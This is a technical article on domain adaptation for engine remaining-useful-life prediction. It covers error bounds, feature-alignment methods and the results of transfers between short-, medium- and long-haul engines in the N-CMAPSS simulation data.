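The sensor gives information about $w$ but not about $u_1, u_2, \dots$, which depend on the airline's schedule. An engine at $w = 5$ has 50 flights left if it stays on short routes, 25 if it moves to long ones now, and 40 if it moves after 30 more short flights. All three answers fit the same sensor history, so a better sensor or a larger network would not help to choose between them.

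A trend contains some information about how an engine is used. The corrected reading rises by 0.2 per flight on short routes and by 0.4 on long ones, so a window of 30 flights can show how fast an engine is wearing. This helps as long as the engine keeps flying similar routes, but if it changed routes yesterday, the trend still reflects the old ones.

*Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* similarly argues that if wear builds up with load, the forecast is in calendar time, and the future load is unknown, then wear and RUL are only correlated. Even a perfect wear measurement would leave the RUL uncertain.

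Changing the unit doesn't solve the problem either. Seemann and colleagues report that short-haul engines lose exhaust temperature margin relatively faster because they make more take-offs. This may seem to contradict the invented engine, which wears twice as fast per flight on long routes. Both can be true. Suppose a flight of $h$ hours causes wear of

$$r(h) = \frac{1}{15} + \frac{h}{45},$$

where the first part comes from take-off and the second from time in the air. A flight of 1.5 hours then costs 0.1 units and a six-hour flight costs 0.2. On the longer route the engine's life halves in flights, from 100 to 50, and doubles in hours, from 150 to 300.

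Maintenance planners use severity factors for this conversion. Seemann and colleagues describe curves that give a factor for each combination of flight hours per take-off and thrust reduction. An engineer could use such a factor to count each long flight of the invented engine as two short ones. A given amount of wear would then imply the same remaining life on both routes, measured in short-flight equivalents. But manufacturers keep the curves for each engine variant confidential, so Seemann and colleagues had to use averaged ones. A single factor also can't fit creep, fatigue and fouling at once, and the engineer would still need the flight schedule to convert equivalents back into actual flights.

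A usable forecast therefore has to assume a flight plan, even if only implicitly. A model trained on the lives of short-route engines assumes that the engine will keep flying short routes. It is better to make the plan an input. *Uncertainty-Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material-Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory Redeployment* (2026) does this for tools, with a model that takes the current state, recent use and, optionally, planned future use. An airline could do the same to get separate RUL predictions for two routes an engine might fly. If the schedule is uncertain, the airline can sample many possible schedules and calculate an RUL for each. Sankararaman and Goebel's *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?* examines the sources of uncertainty in RUL predictions and how to calculate their combined effect. Future use is the largest source in many applications.

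The simulated N-CMAPSS data barely tests any of this, because its engines never change flight class and so their future use always resembles their past use. Normal wear per flight is also the same in every class, so the dataset is closer to the first half of the worked example, where flight length disturbs the reading, than to the second half, where flight length changes the wear rate.

### What the error bounds guarantee

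Learning theorists have asked how large the target error can be when the source error is small. The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an engine has fewer than 25 flights left. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

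$$\varepsilon_t(h) \leq \varepsilon_s(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are the shares of wrong answers on target and source.

The divergence $\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the source and target readings differ, using pairs of models from the class. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of the source readings and some fraction of the target readings. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs, and calculating it requires no labels. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source readings from target readings. If the classifier makes few errors, the divergence is large.

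The square-root term accounts for the error from estimating the divergence on a finite sample. $m'$ is the number of unlabelled readings from each fleet, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error that any one model in the class can achieve on source and target. If no single model suits both fleets, $\lambda$ is large. Calculating it would require target labels, so the airline can't know its value.

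The invented engine shows how the terms behave when each long flight adds 0.2 units of wear. In this example, readings are spread evenly over each engine's life, there are enough of them to ignore the square root, and the class consists of alarms that go off above a threshold. On short routes, an engine has fewer than 25 flights left when the reading exceeds 615. On long routes, the correct threshold is 620, or 610 after subtracting $10u$ from the reading.

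| | Uncorrected readings | Corrected readings |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bound on target error | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Actual target error | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The correction removes the divergence and cuts the bound by two-thirds, but the alarm is wrong just as often. A quarter of the readings trigger false alarms without the correction, whereas with it a quarter come from engines that should trigger the alarm but don't, which is worse for an airline.

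The square-root term is also a problem for real fleets, because the theorem assumes independent samples and overlapping windows are not independent. Le and Nguyen avoid this in their theory by counting each complete engine life as one sample. For a single threshold ($d = 1$) and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term on FD001 is about 0.15 with the 17,731 windows as samples and 1.5 with the 100 engines. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a term of 1.5 makes the bound uninformative. For engines, the bound is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for calculating a useful limit on the error.

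RUL prediction is regression, meaning that the output is a number instead of a yes or no. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory to this case. Let $L_s(a, b)$ be the average loss between two functions $a$ and $b$ on source readings, and $L_t(a, b)$ the same on target readings. They replace the divergence by the discrepancy distance,

$$\text{disc} = \max_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| L_s(h, h') - L_t(h, h') \right|,$$

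and show that

$$L_t(h, f_t) \leq L_t(h_t^*, f_t) + L_s(h, h_s^*) + \text{disc} + L_s(h_s^*, h_t^*).$$

Here $f_t$ is the true relation on the target, and $h_s^*$ and $h_t^*$ are the best models in the class for the source and the target. The terms on the right are the error of $h_t^*$, the gap between the trained model and $h_s^*$, the difference between the two sets of readings, and the gap between $h_s^*$ and $h_t^*$. For the invented engine with corrected readings and absolute error as the loss, the first three terms are zero and the last is 25 flights. The actual average error is also 25 flights, so the bound is exact in this case.

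The loss has to be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from $a$ to $c$ can't exceed the distance from $a$ to $b$ plus that from $b$ to $c$. Absolute error meets both conditions, but squared error violates the triangle inequality because the squared error between 0 and 20 is 400, while two steps of 10 add up to 200. The same proof still works for its root, RMSE. The NASA score is not symmetric, since it treats late and early errors differently, and its exponential growth violates the triangle inequality. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for the NASA score, which is the measure meant to reflect the consequences of a late warning.

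*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes later regression guarantees based on the same distance. They apply to kernel methods such as support vector regression, not to the deep networks common in RUL research.

### How alignment can raise the error

These bounds suggest a strategy called alignment. The airline can't change $\lambda$, but it can train a network to keep the source error small while also making the divergence small, by learning internal features that look alike in both fleets. For instance, it can train the features so that a second network can't tell from them which fleet each reading came from.

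Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that alignment can fail completely. In their example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2, and a simple rule classifies both without error. They then shift both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1. The features now match perfectly, but wherever the correct source answer is yes, the correct target answer is no, and vice versa. For any input, a model's answer is therefore right for one fleet and wrong for the other, so a perfect source model gets every target answer wrong. Alignment has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and this increase cannot be detected from the unlabelled data.

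They also proved a more general limit for yes-or-no questions:

$$\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_t \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\left( d_{JS}(P_s^Y, P_t^Y) - d_{JS}(P_s^Z, P_t^Z) \right)^2.$$

$P^Y$ is the distribution of the correct answers, $P^Z$ is that of the features, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. The limit applies when the answers differ more between fleets than the features do. Better alignment then raises the lowest combined error that any model can reach. If the source error is close to zero, nearly all of this combined error is on the target.

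With perfectly aligned features, a model raises the alarm equally often in both fleets. On the invented engine, the alarm should go off for 25 percent of short-route readings and 50 percent of long-route ones. Because these rates differ by 25 percentage points, the model's error rates on the two fleets must add up to at least 25 percent. The theorem's lower bound on that sum is only 2.4 percent here, so it can greatly understate the error.

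The same argument applies to RUL. Perfect alignment gives both fleets the same average prediction. If the fleets' true average RULs are 50 and 25 flights, the average absolute errors on the two fleets add up to at least 25 flights.

Alignment methods are especially prone to error when the target fleet is young. Suppose long flights cause no more wear than short ones, but the long-route engines have made only 20 flights each. Their RUL lies between 80 and 100 flights and averages 90, while RUL over the source engines' complete lives averages 50. A method that matches these healthy engines to a full range of healthy and worn ones must make errors that add up to at least 40 flights. Alignment causes these errors, since the simple subtraction would have given perfect forecasts when flight length does not affect wear.

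Zhao and colleagues observed something like this when they moved digit classifiers between three image collections with different mixes of digits. Accuracy on the target rose within ten training iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. Classifying digits is very different from predicting engine life, but an airline without target labels would also have difficulty knowing when to stop training.

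### Which assumptions hold for engines

Guarantees for domain adaptation usually assume that something stays the same across domains. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) lists two common assumptions. Covariate shift assumes that the distribution of inputs changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Label shift assumes that the distribution of answers changes but $P(x \mid y)$, the distribution of readings for each answer, does not.

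| Assumption | Does it hold for engines on new routes? |
|---|---|
| Samples are independent | Not for windows; roughly for whole engine lives |
| A reading implies the same RUL in both fleets | No, if the new routes change the wear rate |
| A given RUL goes with the same readings in both fleets | No; with 25 flights left, the invented engine reads 615 on short routes and 620 on long ones |
| RUL has the same spread in both fleets | No, if lifespans differ or the target engines are still young |
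| Target readings fall within the source range | In part; cruise readings may overlap, but flight lengths may not |
| One model can suit both fleets | Plausibly, if it receives flight length as an input |

Even when some of these hold, they may not be enough. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that without target labels, no algorithm can guarantee success from an unchanged $P(y \mid x)$ combined with only a small divergence or only a good joint model. They also constructed pairs of problems with the same training data in which reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, greatly helps in one problem and badly hurts in the other.

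Two engine fleets can give the same distribution of readings but have different remaining lives. For example, one long-route fleet might wear at 0.1 per flight and another at 0.2. If a researcher pools readings from whole lives and ignores their order, both fleets give readings spread evenly from 610 to 630. Any algorithm must then produce the same model for both, although the correct answers differ by a factor of two. Keeping the readings in order distinguishes the fleets, because one fleet's readings rise twice as fast.

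The model still has to learn what a faster rise means, and it can't do so from short-route engines that all wear at the same rate. A varied source fleet therefore helps. In Le and Nguyen's theory, a uniform fleet is easier to predict on average, but training on it prepares a model poorly for engines at the extremes. Variety adds an error that more engines of the same kind won't remove. In practice, giving the model the flight history that explains why the engines differ should remove some of this error.

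### Flight length is both a disturbance and a cause of wear

In the worked example, flight length adds 10 to the reading, which hides the wear, and doubles the wear rate, which shortens the remaining life. An ideal model would ignore the first effect and use the second. Alignment can't separate the two effects, because it penalises any feature that differs between the fleets.

In the alarm example, if the model receives $u$, the rule "raise the alarm when $x - 5u$ exceeds 615" is correct on both routes, so $\lambda$ is 0. But $u$ also identifies the fleet perfectly, so half the divergence rises to 1 and the bound becomes useless. If alignment removes every trace of $u$, the divergence falls to 0 and $\lambda$ rises to 0.25. The bound is then much lower, but the model can no longer use the rule that was correct on both routes.

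Keeping $u$ is not enough, because short-route data has $u = 0$ throughout and so can't determine the coefficient −5. The coefficient has to come from another source, such as a few complete long-route lives or a severity factor based on engine physics.

The trade-off also arises outside this example. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) derives exactly which combinations of accuracy and invariance are possible in regression. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that full invariance is too strict when source and target partly overlap, and gives examples in which a model trained only on the source does better than an aligned one. It attributes this to the same loss of information, because features that no longer determine the original reading may no longer determine the answer.

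Aligning whole flights can also mix up their phases. Nejjar and colleagues point out that climb, cruise and descent take up different shares of short and long flights and affect wear differently. If, hypothetically, cruise made up 40 percent of the readings on short flights and 80 percent on long ones, matching the overall distributions would force at least 40 percent of the long-flight readings, all from cruise, to match readings from climb or descent. Matching cruise with cruise avoids this error, but it doesn't restore information about how many hours each flight spent in cruise.

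In *Leveraging working-condition-related features for enhanced cross-domain remaining useful life prediction*, Chen and Zio (2025) used one part of their network to extract features that are alike across working conditions and another to extract features that depend on those conditions. The RUL predictor uses both. They report a 9.3 percent reduction in RMSE over twelve transfer scenarios. This is consistent with the theory, but the reduction alone doesn't prove that the condition-related features caused it, because the design also adds other components to the network.

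## Experiments between short-, medium- and long-haul engines

In theory, alignment can help or harm, so its effect on engines has to be tested by experiment. The most direct experiments use the flight classes of N-CMAPSS as sub-fleets. Nejjar and colleagues used the subset DS03, which has five short-haul, five medium-haul and five long-haul engines, all with the same combination of faults in the two turbines. They trained a model on one class with known RUL, adapted it with unlabelled readings from another class, and measured its error on that second class. They released the results as a preprint in 2023 and published them in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* in 2024.

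Ordinary N-CMAPSS scores don't measure how well a model trained on one flight class works on another. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) notes that the dataset assigns flight classes to engines at random. The training and test engines therefore have different mixes of classes, but their flight conditions are still fairly similar. Training on one class and testing on another creates a much larger difference, because short flights are lower and slower and cover only part of the range of conditions in long flights.

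Nejjar and colleagues tested three of the six possible transfers between classes: short to medium, short to long, and medium to long. They expected these to be the hardest because data from shorter flights don't cover the conditions of longer ones.

The network is small, with about 6,000 weights. Its input is a window of 50 readings taken ten seconds apart, each containing the 14 sensor values and four flight conditions. Three convolutional layers turn each window into 50 numbers, called features, and two more layers estimate the RUL from them. A window covers only about eight minutes, so the network can't use trends over many flights, which could show how fast an engine is wearing.

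### Replacing the averages

The simplest of the methods is adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN). Many networks contain layers that rescale each internal value $h$ during training:

$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $h$, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. AdaBN trains the network on the source alone. It then replaces the source values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with those of the target and leaves every other weight as it was.

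This works for the invented engine with the reading $x = 600 + 2w + 10u$ if the normalisation acts directly on the reading. Over a whole life, the readings average 610 on short routes and 620 on long ones, so subtracting each fleet's own average removes the extra 10 and makes the wear estimate exact.

But suppose the long-route engines are young, with wear between 0 and 2 on a scale where 10 means failure, and their readings run from 610 to 614. Normalisation stretches this narrow range to match the full range of the source, so the model estimates a wear of 10 for an engine whose real wear is 2 and which has 80 percent of its life left. This happens because AdaBN removes differences in the averages whether they come from flight conditions or from wear.

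### Matching distributions with kernels

Multi-kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MK-MMD) adds a penalty to the training for any difference between the distributions of the source and target features. Comparing only their averages would miss large differences. If every source feature equals 5, while half of the target features equal 0 and the other half 10, both averages are 5 even though the distributions share no values.

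The method therefore compares features in pairs. A Gaussian kernel $k(a, b)$ is a measure of similarity that equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For source features $f_s$ and target features $f_t$, the penalty is

$$\text{MMD} = \text{mean}\,k(f_s, f_s') + \text{mean}\,k(f_t, f_t') - 2\,\text{mean}\,k(f_s, f_t),$$

with each mean taken over all pairs. If the two distributions are the same, pairs from different fleets are as similar as pairs from one fleet, and the penalty is zero. A single kernel mostly detects differences at its own scale, so Nejjar and colleagues add up five kernels with width parameters from 0.01 to 100. Training then minimises

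$$\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda\,\text{MMD},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the RUL error on the source and the weight $\lambda$ is a setting that the researcher chooses. (It has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ of the error bounds.)

### Training against a discriminator

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns its own measure of difference. A second small network, the discriminator, receives the features and estimates the probability $\hat{d}$ that they came from the target. With $d = 1$ for target windows and $d = 0$ for source windows, its loss is

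$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\left(d \log \hat{d} + (1 - d)\log(1 - \hat{d})\right).$$

A discriminator that always answers 0.5 has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The two networks train against each other. The discriminator adjusts its weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_d$, while the layers that produce the features adjust theirs to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_y - \rho\lambda\mathcal{L}_d.$$

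The feature extractor is trained to produce features that predict RUL on the source data and make the discriminator fail. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Ordinary training software can then optimize both objectives in one pass.

Early in training the features carry little information about RUL, and strong pressure to hide the fleet could prevent them from ever acquiring any. DANN therefore raises the strength of the reversed signal gradually,

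$$\rho = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

### Matching climb with climb

All three methods compare whole flights, so they can match cruise readings from one fleet with climb readings from the other. To fix this, Nejjar and colleagues propose giving each phase of flight its own discriminator, a method they call operation profile-specific alignment, or OPS-DANN.

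They define the phases by the rate of change of altitude instead of the usual names. An aircraft is ascending if it gains at least 0.5 feet per second, descending if it loses at least that much, and otherwise in steady flight. A filter removes brief switches between labels. An aircraft that changes altitude during cruise counts as steady, then ascending or descending, then steady again. Such changes seem to be common in the data. *CruiseBench* counts only the longest level stretch of each flight as cruise, which selects 26 percent of the readings in DS03.

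With hard assignment, each window goes only to the discriminator for its own phase. If $z_j$ is 1 for that phase $j$ and 0 for the other two, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\sum_{j=1}^{3} z_j \left(d \log \hat{d}_j + (1 - d)\log(1 - \hat{d}_j)\right).$$

Steady flight makes up a larger share of long routes. A discriminator that receives only steady-flight data can't use this difference to identify the fleet, so training doesn't favour features that mask it by mixing up the flight phases.

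Some windows fall between phases, for example while an aircraft levels off. Soft assignment replaces $z_j$ with a probability $\hat{z}_j$ from an additional classifier trained to predict the phase from the features. A window with probabilities of 0.6 for ascent and 0.4 for steady flight counts 60 percent towards the ascent discriminator and 40 percent towards the steady-flight discriminator.

For comparison, Nejjar and colleagues also built a multi-class variant with one discriminator and six classes, one for each combination of fleet and phase. This variant trains the features to be uninformative about both fleet and phase, whereas the separate-discriminator designs do so only for fleet.

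### How much of the gap adaptation closed

The table gives the RMSE on the target engines, with the standard deviation across training runs. The last row is for a model trained on labelled data from the target engines, whose error is the lowest one could reasonably expect from adaptation.

| Model | Short to long | Short to medium | Medium to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.34 ± 2.12 | 4.59 ± 0.51 | 2.63 ± 0.19 |
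| AdaBN | 7.13 ± 0.72 | 5.03 ± 0.66 | 3.23 ± 0.26 |
| MK-MMD | 4.76 ± 0.57 | 4.40 ± 0.42 | 2.64 ± 0.20 |
| DANN | 4.38 ± 0.56 | 4.07 ± 0.23 | 2.75 ± 0.35 |
| OPS-DANN, hard | 3.90 ± 0.56 | 3.71 ± 0.20 | 2.66 ± 0.23 |
| OPS-DANN, soft | 4.00 ± 0.33 | 3.86 ± 0.18 | 2.72 ± 0.20 |
| OPS-DANN, multi-class | 3.97 ± 0.65 | 3.93 ± 0.46 | 2.58 ± 0.20 |
| Trained on target labels | 2.17 | 3.16 | 2.17 |

A drop from 7.34 to 3.90 sounds large, but what matters is how much of the avoidable error it removes. The share of the gap closed is

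$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{unadapted}} - \text{RMSE}_{\text{adapted}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{unadapted}} - \text{RMSE}_{\text{target-trained}}}.$$

The best method closed about 67 percent of the gap ($3.44 / 5.17$) when moving from short- to long-haul engines, 62 percent from short to medium, and 11 percent from medium to long. The 11 percent comes from a difference of 0.05 between two averages whose runs vary by about 0.2, so it is indistinguishable from no improvement.

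These shares also reflect the best method for each transfer, chosen after the results were known. An airline without target labels has to choose a method in advance. If it had chosen hard assignment, it would have closed 67 percent of the first gap and 62 percent of the second, but slightly increased the error on the medium-to-long transfer.

The 67 percent is less precise than it looks, because the unadapted model's results vary so much. If its average were one standard deviation lower, at 5.22, the same adapted model would have closed 43 percent of the gap, and if it were one higher, 76 percent. This spread is also a practical problem, because an airline that trains one model without adaptation may get a tolerable one or a very bad one, and can't tell which without labels. AdaBN cut the spread on this transfer to about a third of its original size, and the other adaptation methods cut it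 further.

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training itself. Plain DANN closed 57 percent of the gap from short to long and 36 percent from short to medium. Separate discriminators added 9 and 25 percentage points. The evidence for this extra gain is weaker from short to long, where the RMSE fell by 0.48 and the runs of each method vary by 0.56. If each method had five runs, for example, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, compared with 2.6 from short to medium.

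AdaBN barely helped from short- to long-haul engines and caused negative transfer on the other two tasks. Some of this may be due to the batch normalisation layers that AdaBN needs, which Nejjar and colleagues added to its network but not to the others. Testing an unadapted network with the same layers would have separated their effect from that of the adaptation.

The methods rank somewhat differently on the NASA score than on RMSE. From short to long, AdaBN had a slightly lower RMSE than the unadapted model but a worse score, 1.82 against 1.74, because it overestimated RUL. From medium to long, hard assignment had a slightly higher RMSE than the unadapted model but a better score, 1.20 against 1.24. Nejjar and colleagues attribute such improvements in the other aligned models to predicting failure too early rather than too late. An airline might prefer these forecasts even though their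 average error is no smaller.

All these comparisons use one type of network, and the methods might rank differently with another. In *CruiseBench*, the best model on cruise data, TSMixer, did marginally worse than a convolutional model on full flights, with a mean error of 3.00 flights against 2.95. On DS03, the standard deviation between TSMixer's runs rose from 0.03 flights to 1.33 when the windows came from full flights, while the convolutional model stayed much steadier. Mixed flight phases can evidently destabilise some networks and hardly affect others, so the benefit of treating the phases separately may also depend on the network.

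### Why similar features did not always predict better

To measure how alike the features had become, Nejjar and colleagues trained a fresh classifier to tell the fleets apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the proxy A-distance is

$$\hat{d}_A = 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

It is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when the classifier does no better than chance. It is the practical substitute for the divergence in the error bounds.

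The distance between fleets is a fair guide to how hard a transfer is, but not to which method predicts best. It was largest from short to long, smaller from short to medium and almost zero from medium to long, and the unadapted model's errors followed the same order. From short to medium, however, hard assignment had a lower RMSE than plain DANN or soft assignment, even though it left the fleets easier to tell apart.

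This fits the theory, because a network that outputs the same features for every window has a distance of zero but can't predict remaining life. Features can also look alike because training has matched worn engines with healthy ones, or cruise with climb.

The transfer from medium- to long-haul engines also shows a limit of alignment. The features of the two fleets were already nearly indistinguishable without adaptation, but the error was 21 percent higher than that of the target-trained model. The remaining error did not come from a difference between fleets that a discriminator could find, so alignment had almost no difference to reduce. Before adapting a model, an airline could test whether a classifier can tell its two sub-fleets apart. If it hardly can, these results give little reason to expect that alignment will help.

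It is less clear why separate discriminators sometimes help. The proposed explanation is that they match each phase with its counterpart. Plots of the features partly support this, since with hard and soft assignment the phases form recognisable clusters in which the two fleets overlap. But the multi-class variant is designed to erase the phases, and its plot shows a single cluster. Its error from short to long was still 3.97, practically the same as the 3.90 of hard assignment. From short to medium it did somewhat worse, 3.93 against 3.71, but its runs varied by 0.46. All these variants used phase labels in training, and the experiment doesn't establish that the error fell because the phases were kept apart.

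### The missing unit

Nejjar and colleagues don't state the unit of their RMSE. They describe RUL as a number of flights, but they train on a scaled label that falls from 1, when the fault begins, to 0 at the end of life.

The errors can't be on this 0-to-1 scale, because no error there can exceed 1. They must have been converted either to flights or to percentage points of the engine's life after the fault. The NASA score doesn't show which, since its formula accepts either number. The scores must also have been averaged, another step the paper doesn't document. Its formula is a sum over all windows in which each term is at least 1, so scores between 1.20 and 1.82 can only be averages.

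The two readings differ moderately. *CruiseBench* reports that the 15 engines of DS03 made 1,101 flights in all, about 73 each, and that the shortest period from fault to end of life was 41 flights. The average period after the fault must therefore be between 41 and 73 flights.

| | If the unit is flights | If the unit is percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, short to long (7.34) | 7.3 flights | 3.0 to 5.4 flights |
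| Best adapted, short to long (3.90) | 3.9 flights | 1.6 to 2.9 flights |
| Always guessing half of the life after the fault | 12 to 21 flights | 29 percentage points |

The last row is a simple guess for comparison, assuming readings spread evenly over that period. Whichever unit applies, even the unadapted model did much better than this guess, so it had learned something about wear that carries over to longer flights. The shares of the gap closed are ratios, so they don't depend on the unit.

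### Where the test is easier than an airline's problem

The model starts predicting only once a fault has begun, and Nejjar and colleagues assume that another system has detected the onset correctly. This excludes the early part of an engine's life, when little can be learned from the readings. The time of onset is also a strong clue to the remaining life, but the network doesn't use it. For the three test engines of DS02, a simple countdown from 41 starting at the onset would never be off by more than two flights. The engines of DS03 may vary more, but such a countdown is the obvious baseline for a model that starts at a known onset, and the comparison doesn't include one.

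Scaling RUL by each engine's own lifetime hides how many flights the engine has left, which an airline needs to know. Halfway through the invented engine's life, the scaled label is 0.5 on both routes, but 50 flights remain on short routes and only 25 on long ones. An airline can't schedule maintenance from even a perfect prediction of 0.5, because converting it into flights requires the engine's total life, which nobody knows until it ends.

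The same scaling makes alignment safer. Every engine's labels run from 1 to 0, so they have nearly the same distribution in both fleets, which is when matching the features does the least harm. The unlabelled target data also include every reading up to the end of life, so alignment can't match the healthy engines of a young fleet to worn ones here. An airline whose oldest long-route engine is two years old would not have those later readings.

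There is no split between training and test engines, so an adapted model trains on the readings, though not the RUL, of the same engines it is scored on. That may be acceptable for an airline that wants forecasts for its current fleet, but it doesn't show how the model would perform on long-haul engines delivered next year.

The missing split matters more for the target-trained model. If this model was scored on the engines whose labels it had learned from, 2.17 and 3.16 are training errors, and its errors on new engines would be higher. The gaps would then be smaller, and adaptation would have closed a larger share of them. For example, if the true error on long-haul engines were 3.0 instead of 2.17, hard assignment would have closed 79 percent of the gap from short to long. There would have been no gap from medium to long, since the unadapted model already reached 2.63. That model, trained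 on medium-haul engines, had a lower error on long-haul engines than the model trained on medium-haul labels had on medium-haul engines (3.16). Some engines are easier to predict than others whatever the training data, so errors on different targets can't be compared directly.

Nejjar and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate and the weight of the alignment loss only on the transfer from short to long, then reused them for the other two transfers. If they picked the settings with the lowest error on the long-haul engines, they used labels that an airline in this situation doesn't have. In that case, the results from short to medium are more trustworthy, although the medium-haul engines are still part of the same simulated subset. The search covered 54 combinations for MK-MMD and 18 for DANN, but only 5 for hard assignment and 9 for soft, so it did not favour the new methods.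 Reusing settings caused a problem for AdaBN, which failed to converge from medium to long and needed its second-best settings.

The simulation also leaves out some differences between short- and long-haul engines. Nejjar and colleagues cite the high stress of take-off, which short-haul engines undergo more often per hour, as a reason for treating the classes as separate domains. But N-CMAPSS does not include take-off, and since normal wear per flight is the same in every class, the experiment hardly tests what happens when longer flights change the rate of wear.

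The short-haul source data are also unusually repetitive, because the five engines together fly each of the 18 recorded short flights about twenty times on average. A real short-haul sub-fleet would fly in more varied weather and to more airports. Training on such varied flights might make the unadapted model better than it was here and leave less room for adaptation to improve it.

### From long flights to short ones

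The three omitted transfers all go from longer flights to shorter ones. Nejjar and colleagues presumed that these would be easier, which is plausible because longer flights cover more of the range of flight conditions, but they reported no results for them. An airline that moves engines from long routes to short ones therefore can't use this study to estimate its prediction error.

*Uncertainty-aware Remaining Useful Life predictor* (2021) notes that the DS02 training data don't fully represent the short, low flights of test engine 14. This shows that training on longer flights doesn't automatically cover shorter ones, though one engine can't support a conclusion about a sub-fleet.

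The direction of transfer seems to matter a great deal for methods that adapt a trained model without using the source data again. *Test-Time Adaptation for Cross-Domain Remaining Useful Life Prediction* evaluated four such methods, mainly on the older C-MAPSS data, and found that they helped only when the source had more varied operating conditions than the target. A check on N-CMAPSS confirmed the dependence on direction. Adaptive batch normalisation offered the best balance of risk and benefit, and it matched or beat the more elaborate methods in five of six transfers.

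This makes the poor results of AdaBN in the flight-class experiment easier to understand. Its source was always the sub-fleet with the narrower conditions. New averages can shift and stretch the target readings into the range on which the network trained, but the network still has no training data on how an engine responds at altitudes and speeds missing from the source. AdaBN might do better from long-haul to short-haul, because the network would train on a wider range of conditions. The table above therefore doesn't show that AdaBN is useless for sub-fleets in general.

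### Later work on flight classes

Few later studies transfer models between flight classes. Wang and colleagues, for example, group their N-CMAPSS experiments by subset (DS01, DS02 and DS03), so each group mixes flight classes. The closest successor, *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Zhou and Al Kontar, 2026), returns to DS03 and predicts RUL as a number of flights, without scaling by lifetime.

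Their set-up is easier in one respect, because the sources include relevant engines, although the method must find them among many. Each of the five long-haul engines serves as the target in turn, and the other 14 engines, including the remaining four long-haul ones, are sources with complete records. The set-up is harder in another respect, because the method starts early in the target engine's life and receives no information about when the fault begins.

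The method corrects the 14 sensor readings for flight conditions, fits a smooth curve to each over the flights made so far, and combines the curves into a health indicator. It predicts RUL as the number of flights until this indicator crosses the level at which source engines failed, without using a neural network for the forecast. Each source engine has a weight that sets how much it influences the curves. The method starts with a guess at these weights and revises them as data from the target engine accumulate.

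A large language model makes the guess. It receives tables of anonymous source engines and one sentence saying that the target belongs to the long-haul class, and it picks the most relevant engine from small groups. A second version, called uniform here, starts with equal weights and relies on the sensor data alone. The errors below are measured in flights and were obtained with Claude Opus 4.7 as the language model.

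| Share of life observed | Language model's guess | Uniform | All sources pooled | Target engine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | 8.2 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 30% | 7.3 | 8.0 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.6 | 49.2 | 7.5 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 48.9 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 48.4 | 1.6 |

Selecting relevant engines worked far better than pooling all of them, but the size of the gap is due more to the pooled model than to differences between flight classes. For the first 30 percent of life, every pooled forecast hit the method's upper limit, which is the longest life of any source engine. These forecasts were failed extrapolations that a better pooled model might have avoided.

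The language model's contribution is uncertain. At 10 percent of life it lowered the error by 2.3 flights compared with equal starting weights, but the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from 5.7 flights better to 2.2 flights worse. At 70 percent of life, equal weights did better. Chen and colleagues say five target engines are too few for firm conclusions. The language models mostly recognised long-haul engines by flight duration, which an airline could sort in a spreadsheet. More usefully, even equal starting weights brought the early error down to about 8 flights, so the sensor data alone largely identified the right engines.

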